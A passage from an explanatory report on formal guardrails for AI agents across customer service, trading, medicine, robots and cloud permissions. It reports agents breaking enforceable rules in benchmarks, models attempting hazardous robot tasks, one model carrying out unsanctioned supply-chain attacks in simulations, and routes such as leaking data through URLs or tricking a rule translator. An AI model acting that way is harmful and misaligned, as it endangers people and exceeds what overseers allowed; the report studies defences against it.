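| τ²-bench | Customer service | 42 of 51 (82%) |
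| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| Total | | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Of the 93 policies, 88 need only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on a ticket before cancelling it. The other five, all medical, need rules about the order of events or the flow of information. A business with policies like these would seldom use the temporal operators and data labels that the more elaborate guardrails offer.

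The requirements that code couldn't enforce were mostly about tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. An engineer can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can enforce. For example, τ²-bench forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This cruder rule would also deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back".

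Finally, the team ran agents with and without guardrails for the enforceable rules.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke a rule, no guardrail | Success, no guardrail | Success, guardrail |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench (airline) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench (airline) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails reject every call that breaks one of these rules, so violations necessarily fell to zero. The gains in task success are less certain. Only those on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant, and GPT-5's gain on airline tasks is one task out of 50. On the medical tasks, an unguarded agent succeeded 64% of the time when it had generic web tools instead of the eight specific ones, so much of the gain there may only make up for the choice of tools. Still, these results don't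 suggest that simple, exact rules make an agent less useful. LEANGUARD's retail agents did perform worse with guardrails, but they ran on smaller models and under a stricter rule.

### Customer service

A shop's agent meets most of the criteria for a proof about money and identity. The sums are small, the facts are in the shop's own database, and if the agent refuses a request, Davis usually only has to make a phone call. Because dishonest customers will look for gaps, the limits on refund amounts and repeats should have a solver proof, which an ordinary engineering team can produce. Tests are enough for lesser rules, such as which items a customer can exchange.

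Proving that an agent's replies follow the rules is harder. Under τ²-bench's rules, the agent may give only information that came from the customer or a tool, but no formula separates a fair paraphrase from an invention. Breaking this rule can cost money. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. For now, it is adequate to measure the error rate of replies on a sample of real conversations and use a second model to catch some of the bad replies. Permissions also need to be fitted to each job, since LEANGUARD's telecom agents lost almost no useful work to the same guardrail that stopped its agents handling travel from completing anything.

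### Cloud permissions

Permissions are the easiest agent rules to prove things about, because engineers already write them in a formal language and a solver can examine the whole policy. The proofs are also worth the effort, because a wrong permission may cause no harm for months and then let an attacker copy a customer database in minutes.

Watson (2026), in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, reduced an early version of NVIDIA's prover to two yes-or-no questions: can data leave the sandbox, and can the agent write where it was only supposed to read? The change removed four advisory checks, including one for overly broad permissions. Two firm answers are probably more useful to an engineer than a page of warnings, but "can data leave" needs a careful definition because permission to read any external site also lets an agent leak data. For example, the agent could request a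 page whose address contains a customer's card number, and the server's owner would find the number in the logs.

Security teams most want a rule that an agent has only the access its task requires, but nobody can yet state that rule precisely. The agent often learns what a task requires only partway through. A company can approximate the rule with the decisions listed in Oracle's *From AI Assistance to Governed AI Action*, such as who can act, which data they can change, when they need approval and what the system denies by default.

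For most of this work, it is enough to run a solver proof at every policy change and test the software that enforces the policy. To protect against forgotten routes, NVIDIA's supervisor program keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and substitutes them only after a request passes its checks. Refusing a request is usually safe here, but a guardrail that blocks a repair during an outage will prolong the outage.

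### Payments and trading

In 2012 an unchecked algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. At that speed a firm can't rely on a person to notice in time. US brokers that give access to markets must therefore have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds a preset capital limit or has an abnormal price or size.

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes to meet this requirement with a design called the Lean-Agent Protocol. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean. When an agent proposes to buy 50,000 Apple shares, a separate program intercepts the order, looks up the firm's capital, and turns the order into a statement to prove:

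$$\text{Value}(\text{order}) \le 0.10 \times \text{Capital}.$$

The order goes to the market only if Lean's kernel verifies that statement.

In a hypothetical case, shares cost $200 each, so the order is worth $10 million. The firm has $120 million available, which sets the limit at $12 million, and the order passes. If the capital figure drops by $10 million after each order, the same order passes twice more and fails on the fourth attempt, when the limit is down to $9 million. But if the figure updates only once a minute, the agent can place twelve such orders in a few seconds, each with a valid proof, and commit all $120 million.

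Even a perfectly up-to-date figure gives weak protection, because an agent that spends exactly 10% of the remaining capital each time will commit 90% of the starting capital in 22 trades ($0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$). To prevent a loss like Knight's, the firm needs a limit on the running total, including unfilled orders. An engineer could prove by induction that the agent stays within this limit, much like the ban on repeated refunds.

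The value of the order is also uncertain. Rashie's example is a market order, which executes at whatever price is available, so the guardrail has to estimate the price before it is known.

Rashie identifies the translation step as the main vulnerability. If an attacker gets Aristotle to give a restricted action the name of a permitted one, the kernel will verify a proof that the action is allowed. Rashie proposes a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols and a filter that strips out untrusted text. Rashie also relies on a sandbox to contain the damage if the translation fails. That seems wrong for trades, because a trade that passes the check is supposed to leave the sandbox.

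Other claims for the design also go too far. The advertised speed of 5 microseconds per check is the average time Amazon's Cedar takes to evaluate an access request with a program written in Lean. This design has to construct and check a proof for each order, and Rashie has no measurements of that. A separate proof for each order may also be unnecessary, since the check only compares two numbers. A firm could prove its comparison program correct once and then run it on every order, as LEANGUARD does.

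Rashie also argues that a probabilistic filter would violate the regulation, which requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". But that phrase specifies who must run the controls. The regulation also requires the controls to be "reasonably designed", which is a lower standard than mathematical certainty.

Nobody can yet state the ban on market manipulation as an exact rule. Rashie mentions the 2007 "Hammer" case, in which simple algorithms were used to move settlement prices illegally on the NYMEX futures exchange. Every order in such a scheme could be within its size limit, because the offence lies in the purpose. Similarly, a company can prove that its agent never pays a supplier more than the total of the approved invoices, but not that the invoices are genuine.

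For limits on totals, a solver proof or a machine-checked proof is worth having now, together with a second limit operated by another party, such as the firm's bank or clearing broker. The best part of Rashie's plan is its first stage, a period in "shadow mode". The guardrail checks the agent's actions after the fact without blocking any, and the firm compares the results with the decisions of human compliance staff. This comparison measures errors in translation and could also expose harmful refusals, such as when a size limit would block an order to close a losing position.

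### Software development

Most of a coding agent's work is easy to reverse because version control keeps the earlier files. Leaked passwords, published packages and deleted production data are the exceptions, and all involve an action that crosses the boundary of the agent's workspace. Proof helps most at that boundary. A solver can show that a policy gives the agent no way to write to the protected main branch, and Tether's Lean proofs cover the flow of labelled secrets.

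Whether the code does what the engineer wanted is a separate question. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had the model Opus 5.5 formalise the company's software kit for building agents, mostly in Lean, and got 16 proposed bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct.

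Code can easily meet its specification without doing what was intended. If a sorting program only has to produce output in order, a program that discards the data and returns an empty list qualifies. "Adds no backdoor" is even harder to specify well, because a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature for administrators.

Tests and human review are still adequate for most code that agents write, as long as the agent works inside a proved boundary and a person approves the code before release. Even Jane Street, a trading firm that depends heavily on its software, found that full formal methods were not worthwhile outside special cases such as hardware design. It now hopes to make formal methods as useful as type systems.

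### Medicine

Agents that handle medical records break checkable rules often enough to justify a guardrail. When simulated users tried to manipulate GPT-5 into a violation on MedAgentBench, 62% of unguarded runs broke at least one enforceable rule. Ordinary code would have stopped the calls that broke these rules. A hospital could go further and prove that the agent never places an order for anyone except the patient whose record the clinician has open.

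Writing the rest of the rules takes medical knowledge. Hong and colleagues built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Ten of the other 11 needed an expert, for instance to list the right dosage units for each drug, and the team didn't have one. The facts are also less reliable than a shop's. An empty allergy field may mean the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, so a rule that always reads it as "no allergies" is dangerous.

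A guardrail that only checks an agent's actions can't catch harmful advice. Suppose an agent summarises a patient's history and leaves out an allergy to penicillin. The doctor reads the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, through the hospital's ordering system. The agent only read a record and wrote some text. The doctor took the harmful action, and the guardrail doesn't check the doctor's orders. LEANGUARD had the same gap in its medical trials.

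The hospital could make the agent send every reply through a tool, so that the guardrail checked advice too. Mediation would then be complete, but the policy would need a formal definition of sound medical advice, which nobody can write. One rule in the MedAgentBench policy requires the assistant to stay neutral and avoid medical judgement. Even that rule is hard to define precisely, because choosing which facts to put in a summary takes judgement.

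Ordinary measures can still prevent some of this harm. The screen can show allergies and current drugs directly from the record, beside the agent's summary. The ordering system can itself check every order for allergies, whether it comes from the doctor or the agent. For the remaining advice, the evidence has to come from studies that have clinicians use the agent on realistic cases and measure how often its errors change the treatment.

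### Robots

The facts a robot's guardrail depends on are hard to observe. A shop's agent can look up an order number, but a robot has to work out from camera images whether the object in its path is a cushion or a child. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. In the simulation, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so these aren't real-world rates.

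Models also carry out dangerous instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra controlled real robot arms. The two models attempted 158 of 160 hazardous trials, not counting a task that involved stabbing a doll. The trials included pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup.

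A guardrail outside the model is therefore badly needed, and some of its rules are easy to state, such as "the arm stays inside its work area". According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), formal methods can give guarantees about a robot's next movement and its longer path. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies them in real time to a four-legged robot that takes commands from a language model. It uses reactive synthesis, in which software builds the guard from a formal specification, so the guard meets the specification whatever commands arrive.

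It is much harder to prove that an agent will follow rules that depend on context. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Even a seemingly exact rule like "Don't pour hot water on people" would require the robot to recognise hot water and predict where a hand will be.

In August 2026, NVIDIA published a note titled "Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?". An experiment in Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) answers part of that question. A simulated arm had to push a cube across a three-by-three grid. The centre cell was off limits until the cube had reached a checkpoint without breaking a rule, which turned a sign green. Before each movement, a learned model predicted the result, and other components extracted relevant facts from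 the prediction, such as the cube's position and the sign's colour. A logic program then applied the rules and removed illegal movements from the plan.

The robot obeyed the law in 64.7% of 400 trials, about 5.9 times as often as a robot without the logic program. While the centre was off limits, it entered in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% once the sign was green. But it still broke the law in more than a third of trials, despite having a component for applying the rules.

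Cognizant attributes such failures to the steps before and after the logic. If the model predicts the wrong position for the cube, the logic program can approve a movement that pushes it into the forbidden cell. The system must then translate the verdict into a physical limit, which can also go wrong. For example, "Stay out of the centre cell" doesn't specify whether the cube has entered when its middle crosses the line or when one corner does. A better proof about the logic would fix neither problem. The system records the rule and the facts behind each verdict, so engineers can tell which step failed.

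In a second experiment, a new rule took effect partway through and required the cube to go back to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 episodes. The robot moved it to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of them, but not in the other 38. This hardly matters for a cube, but a robot that has put a hot pan down next to a child needs to correct the mistake at once.

Speed is another obstacle. Each legal verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, but planning each action took about 12.5 seconds, and a person can walk into a robot's reach much faster than that. Robots working near people therefore need a separate, conventional stop that doesn't depend on the planner. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company designed its robot models to stop when a person enters their area, but this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". For now,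 adequate evidence for a robot near people would include a stop function with its own integrity level, a formal guard on movement, and supervised trials in the place where the robot will work. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if an arm freezes while lifting a patient.

### Evidence for each kind of work

The entries below are a reasoned judgement based on the seven criteria. They are not an existing standard, and no regulator has endorsed them.

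| Work | A rule that engineers can prove | A rule nobody can yet state exactly | Adequate evidence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | No refund exceeds the price paid or happens twice | Tell customers nothing unfounded | Solver proof for money; tests and sampled conversations for the rest |
| Cloud permissions | A policy change stays within an approved maximum | Grant only the access the task requires | Solver proof at every change; tests of the enforcing software |
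| Payments and trading | Total commitments, including pending orders, stay under a limit | Do not manipulate the market | Solver or machine-checked proof; a second, independent limit; a period in shadow mode |
| Software development | The policy gives the agent no write access to the protected branch | The code does what the engineer wanted | Solver proof for the sandbox; tests and human review for the code |
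| Medicine | Every order is for the patient whose record is open | Give sound advice | Proof or exhaustive tests for orders, with rules from clinicians; clinical studies for advice |
| Robots | Commands keep the arm inside its work area, if its sensors are accurate | Do nothing dangerous in this setting | Conventional safety-rated stop; formal guard on movement; supervised trials |

A company should choose a level of proof based more on the criteria than on its industry. A hospital's agent for booking appointments has more in common with the shop's agent than with one that orders drugs, and a trading firm's agent that only drafts reports needs no proof about capital limits.

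### Leaving room for exceptions

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and Davis's bottle comes back on day 31 because the courier lost it for a week. Most clerks would refund her. A guardrail that enforces the deadline exactly will block the refund, and its proof guarantees that the agent can't make an exception.

The shop can write some exceptions into the rule, such as extending the deadline whenever the courier's records show a delay. Cognizant did the same when it opened the centre cell to a robot that had first reached a checkpoint. But nobody can list every good reason for an exception in advance, and each addition makes the policy longer and easier to get wrong.

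A person could instead approve single actions that the ordinary policy forbids. Let $\varphi(a)$ mean that action $a$ satisfies the ordinary policy, $L(a)$ that it respects a few limits that nobody can waive, and $\text{Override}(a)$ that an authorised person has approved exactly this action and nobody has used the approval yet. The guardrail's theorem then becomes

$$\text{allow}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; L(a) \,\land\, \big(\varphi(a) \lor \text{Override}(a)\big).$$

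This is weaker than the original theorem but still worth proving. If $L$ caps every refund at the price paid, a clerk who believes a false story about a courier can lose the shop $54.04 but not $5,404.

The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use, or it could approve its own exceptions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, where users can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. This is convenient, but would be unsafe if the agent could also act through the user's Slack account.

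Exceptions let attackers try to persuade a clerk, and a clerk who approves 49 of 50 requests each day will probably stop reading them. The shop can limit how many overrides each clerk grants and have a colleague check a sample. It should also look for patterns. If clerks grant thirty overrides in a month for late couriers, the deadline rule needs to change.

How an exception should work depends on how much time people have to decide. During an outage, an engineer can approve an emergency repair in a minute or two. Many hospitals let clinicians open a restricted record in an emergency, and the hospital reviews the access afterwards. When an agent is trading at high speed or moving a robot arm, nobody can judge a request in time, so people have to write the exceptions beforehand and keep a way to stop the machine.

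## What does stronger verification cost, and when is it worth the price?

A proof that suits an agent's work can still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. People have to write the formal policy and check that it means what they intended. Someone has to find the proof, then repair it when the policy, the program or the proof tool changes. Once the guardrail is running, it delays every action slightly and blocks some useful ones. For a long time, finding the proof took so much work that the other drawbacks hardly mattered by comparison.

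### The price of seL4

The usual reference point is seL4, the kernel with the proof about secret channels. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind the kernel, gives the figures for 2009, when the group first proved the kernel correct. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Verifying the kernel itself took about twelve of those, and tools and libraries took much of the rest. The group thought it could repeat the work in under ten person-years.

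Dollar estimates differ mainly because some include the cost of one-off tools. The Ganssle Group priced all the work at $200,000 per person-year and got about $700 per verified line, against $20 to $40 for ordinary firmware. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) leaves out the tools and arrives at less than $400 per line. That is two to three times the cost of Pistachio, an unverified kernel that a similar team had built a few years earlier. Pistachio seems a fairer comparison than ordinary firmware, because kernels are harder to write. For conventional certification, Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line at level 6 of the Common Criteria, which would have come to $8.7 million for seL4.

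The group found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during the verification. Testing and student projects had found the other 16 before the verification began in earnest. More testing would presumably have caught some of the 144, but nobody knows how many.

Twenty or so lines of proof per line of code is not a reliable general estimate of verification effort. Published ratios for later systems range from 15:1 down to 5:1, but *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) calls such comparisons misleading. A weaker property or a simpler program needs less proof, so a low ratio may reflect an easier problem rather than rapid progress.

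Most guardrails are easier to verify than a kernel. Even so, suppose verifying the shop's 500-line decision program costs $400 a line, or $200,000 in total. If the program's errors cost $1,000 a year, as in the earlier example, the proof would take 200 years to pay for itself.

### Costs after the proof is finished

By 2015 the proof files for seL4 had grown to about 500,000 lines, as the group added features and proved more about the kernel. Proofs can also need repair when the code stays the same. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a program for copying memory securely that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The latest version of the proof tool couldn't complete the proof for the unchanged program. Ochem knew how to fix this but expected it to take several days, and put it off for years before giving the job to an AI agent.

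Maintenance can also slow down changes a company needs. Inc. Russia reports that Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to be conservative about updating it because audits take so long. A company that adds a tool to its agent every month would have this problem more often.

A guardrail adds little delay at run time if it only evaluates rules whose properties have already been proved. ePCA's logical check took 0.44 milliseconds, so 100,000 checks would take 44 seconds of computing. Constructing a new proof for every action can take far more computing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof of which model generated a reply. This takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the same model.

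### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, the cost of finding proofs fell sharply for at least one kind of property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem, a program verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software to find bugs.

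Each fuzz test targets one entry point of a library. Anthropic turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved them for 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB:

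$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } |x| < 64\text{ MB}:\quad \text{ExitsNormally}(x).$$

No fuzzer could check this by trying every input, since there are about $10^{24}$ possible inputs of just ten bytes. The kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked every proof. Because the statements concern machine instructions for the RISC-V processor design, users don't have to trust the compiler that produced those instructions.

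Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The work took a few weeks. Claude wrote 900 times as many lines of proof as the seL4 team did, in a tiny fraction of the time. But the seL4 theorem shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's theorems show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways.

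Trying to prove these statements exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* lists several others, including a counter that could drop below zero and cause a program to write outside its memory during decompression. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer would be very unlikely to try. Claude also fixed bugs and proved the repaired programs correct, so some of the theorems don't apply to the versions people were using at the time.

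Claude proved stronger properties in a few cases. It showed that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

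The no-crash guarantees assume a simplified model of Linux and cover only single-threaded programs that include all their library code in one file and use a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faulty hardware or entry points outside the 239. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some targets that it could not prove. And a refund program could satisfy the no-crash property but still pay Mei Davis twice.

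### Why the policy becomes the main expense

The property Anthropic chose, that a program does not crash, took little work to specify. Almost every programmer wants this, and the fuzz tests already checked for crashes, so nobody had to ask the maintainers of 123 libraries what each one was for. A shop, by contrast, has no existing test that settles whether a courier's delay extends the deadline for returns, so someone has to decide.

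Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, a job that had previously taken three specialists five months. At $200,000 per person-year, the specialists' work would have cost $250,000. If writing and reviewing the specification costs another $50,000 in both cases (an invented figure), the total falls from $300,000 to about $50,500. The project becomes only six times cheaper, even though the proof becomes 500 times cheaper, because the specification now makes up 99% of the cost.

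A bug-finding experiment gives some evidence that stating the rule is the hard part. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. Claude found eight of the bugs when it had to work out the rule from the code and then argue informally that the code obeyed it, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Supplying the rule also raised the count for ordinary code review from 11 to 20.

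Models are getting better at inferring rules. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the bugs by code review without being given the rules, though it may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data. But a model can only infer a rule if the code contains clues to it. For example, it can't infer a limit on refunds from a program whose developers never thought of one.

Models can draft policies too, but somebody still has to review the drafts. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security. FlashProve has the same difficulty. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and a running program, and the team doesn't promise that all three match. A person has to read the Lean statements to check, and the team supplies a visualiser to help.

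Even a careful review will miss things. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, said in Inc. Russia's report that the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Wilson has an interest in selling tests, but bugs have also been found around other proofs. A company that saves $250,000 on a proof should probably spend part of the money on testing and on people who understand the policy.

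### A rule for choosing a level

A simple way to compare levels of verification is to add up what each would cost in a year. For a level $\ell$, let $V$ be the cost of verification, including the policy and maintenance. Let $U$ be the value of useful work lost through delays and wrongful refusals, and $H$ the expected harm from mistakes that still get through. The company should choose the level that minimises

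$$V(\ell) + U(\ell) + H(\ell).$$

In the airline example from the launch of AWS's Greenlight, an agent makes 100,000 booking changes a day. A 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers a day if each wrong change strands one person. The other figures here are illustrative. Each stranded passenger costs $300, and each useful change the guardrail wrongly refuses costs $5 of a clerk's time.

| Level | Stranded per day | Wrongly refused per day | $V$ ($m a year) | $U$ ($m a year) | $H$ ($m a year) | Total ($m a year) |
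|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No guardrail | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| Tested guardrail | 100 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| Solver proof of the formal policy | 20 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Solver proof and machine-checked program | 19 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Solver proof and longer policy review | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The solver finds gaps in the rules, and closing them makes the rules stricter, so wrongful refusals double. The solver is still worth using, because the airline strands 80 fewer passengers a day than with tests alone.

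The machine-checked proof prevents only one more stranding a day, because most of the remaining mistakes come from false facts and a misunderstood policy. As with the union bound on wrongful refunds, reducing the smallest term hardly changes the total. The proof costs an extra $900,000 a year and prevents about $110,000 of harm. It would pay for itself only if stranding a passenger cost at least about $2,500, or if AI brought the proof's extra cost below $110,000, which may well happen soon. But the airline would still do better to spend $400,000 on a longer policy review, which in this example halves the remaining harm.

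Lost usefulness can reverse the ranking. If the airline's solver-proved policy refused 7.9% of useful changes, in line with LEANGUARD's loss of retail tasks, $U$ would rise to $14.4 million and the total to $17.2 million. The tested guardrail would then be the better choice, even though it strands five times as many passengers.

### Where the rule fails

Expected harm is a poor guide to a loss that the company can't survive. Suppose a fault could make the agent cancel every booking the airline has, at a cost of $5 billion, and the engineers guess that the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year. The expected harm is only $500,000 a year, but an airline worth $2 billion would lose nothing in nearly every year and go bankrupt if the fault occurred.

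The guess is also very uncertain. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $50 million a year, more than every total in the table except the one for no guardrail. By the rule of three, the airline would need 300 years without such a fault to show that the chance is below 1 in 100.

For risks like this, the airline should first set a limit that it won't exceed for any saving, then compare costs only among the designs that meet it. It can't measure whether a design keeps the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, but it can reduce the damage a catastrophe would do. A rule that the agent may cancel at most 200 bookings an hour is short and exact, and proving it takes little work. The airline would then have hours to notice a fault before the losses became serious.

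The calculation also gives the wrong answer if the airline leaves out costs that fall on other people. Suppose it gives each stranded passenger a $20 voucher and ignores the other $280 of the passenger's loss. The tested guardrail then costs the airline $1.8 million a year and the solver proof $2.6 million. The airline would choose the tests and save about $730,000, while its passengers lost an extra $8.2 million. A law requiring full compensation would make the airline include its passengers' losses in the calculation.

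Compensation doesn't help with harms that have no agreed price. A passenger might miss a parent's funeral, or the agent might reveal a passenger's travel plans to a violent former partner. If the airline made up a dollar figure for these harms, its choice of verification level would depend on an arbitrary number. For the worst of them, it seems better to write a firm rule, such as never disclosing an itinerary without a login, and to prove that the guardrail enforces it.

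### DARPA's helicopter

A company can use different levels of verification within one system, proving only the few parts whose failure would do the most damage. Kathleen Fisher led the best-known trial of this approach, HACMS, a DARPA programme on hack-resistant military systems.

According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the programme's researchers developed their tools on a quadcopter with open-source software. Specialists then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* gives the budget of the main aircraft project as US$18 million over four and a half years.

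An unprotected quadcopter was easy to steal. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how a red team broke in through a flaw in the video camera's software, overwrote the encryption keys that protected the link to the ground, and flew the aircraft back to their own base.

The defenders used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025). They didn't verify all the software to the same degree. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a log of the project, records that seL4 ran on the quadcopter's mission board, which handled communication and encryption. A smaller operating system, eChronos, flew the aircraft, and the defenders checked some properties of its code by model checking. The mission board also ran an unverified copy of Linux, which the defenders gave the red team to attack. They relied on seL4 to isolate it from the other software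 in its own partition.

The defenders left other openings. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Cofer, an engineer on the project, says hackers could still use the quadcopter's unprotected Wi-Fi to interrupt its camera but couldn't reach the flight controls or the encryption. The red team also built a virus that could enter the helicopter through a USB port used for storing flight data.

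In the most demanding test, the red team attacked from inside one partition while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots aboard, and failed to break out. DARPA reports that the pilots noticed no effect from the attack and no loss of performance from the new software. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON, and *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* reports that the attackers there also failed. DARPA wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet hacked the system. This is strong evidence that the partitions are isolated from each other, because skilled attackers started inside one and had every reason to break out.

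It's weaker evidence about attacks that don't need to break a wall. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the autopilot's guarantee about incoming messages covered only malformed ones, so an authenticated, correctly formatted command could still direct the aircraft to do something dangerous. Cofer explains that the helicopter's camera can lock on to a spot on the ground and guide the aircraft into an orbit above it. An attacker who controlled the camera in that mode could presumably misdirect the helicopter without touching the flight software.

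The airline could copy the design by treating its agent like the unverified copy of Linux. It would assume that an attacker already controls the agent, keep all booking credentials outside it, and focus its proofs on the guardrail between the two. A hijacked agent could then make only the booking changes that the formal policy allows, but it could still move a passenger to the wrong flight with a request that satisfies every rule.

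## How long does a guardrail proof stay good enough?

Hackers at DEF CON in 2021 failed to break into a quadcopter whose defences came from a DARPA programme that had ended in 2016. But a shop shouldn't expect a proof about its refund guardrail to stay good enough for five years without review.

A correct theorem stays true, though someone may discover that its proof always contained an error, like the false axiom in Cryspen's library. But over time the assumptions may stop holding, the policy may become inadequate, and people may change how much risk they accept.

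Let $N$ be the number of refunds a year, $\Pr(B)$ the chance that a refund breaks the policy the shop intended, $L$ the average loss when one does, and $R$ the yearly loss that the people who bear it will accept. If no single loss could ruin anyone, the guardrail is good enough while

$$N \cdot \Pr(B) \cdot L \le R.$$

In the earlier example of a shop with 500 refunds a day and one error in 10,000, the left side is about $1,000 a year. That is within the limit for a shop that accepts losses of $2,000 a year. But all four quantities can change while the guardrail and its proof stay the same.

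### New tools and permissions

Suppose that in June the shop lets its agent issue store credit, which the formal policy doesn't mention. Mei Davis can then collect her money twice, once in cash and once in credit, and rechecking the old proof reveals nothing. The shop needs a wider theorem, for example that for every order $r$,

$$\text{Cash}(r) + \text{Credit}(r) \le \text{Paid}(r).$$

If an engineer gives a solver the old rules and asks for a case that breaks this inequality, the solver will find one at once, such as 54.04 for all three amounts.

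Permissions can also grow without any decision by the shop. A payment company may add a function to its service, and the shop's existing key may already allow the agent to use it.

### A more capable model

The theorem holds whichever model proposes the tool calls, so the shop can replace the model without redoing the proof. This is an advantage over statistical evidence, which the shop would have to collect again for the new model.

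Newer models usually make fewer mistakes, but some of the shop's confidence in complete mediation may come from watching a weaker agent. If that agent never used a general database tool to give a customer credit, it may have lacked the ability to work out how.

Newer models also don't always stay within their instructions more reliably. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other systems rely on. AISI also disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These results don't predict what the shop's agent will do, because a refund desk is very different from a hacking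 test, but they are a good reason to close every forgotten route before installing a stronger model.

### Stronger attackers

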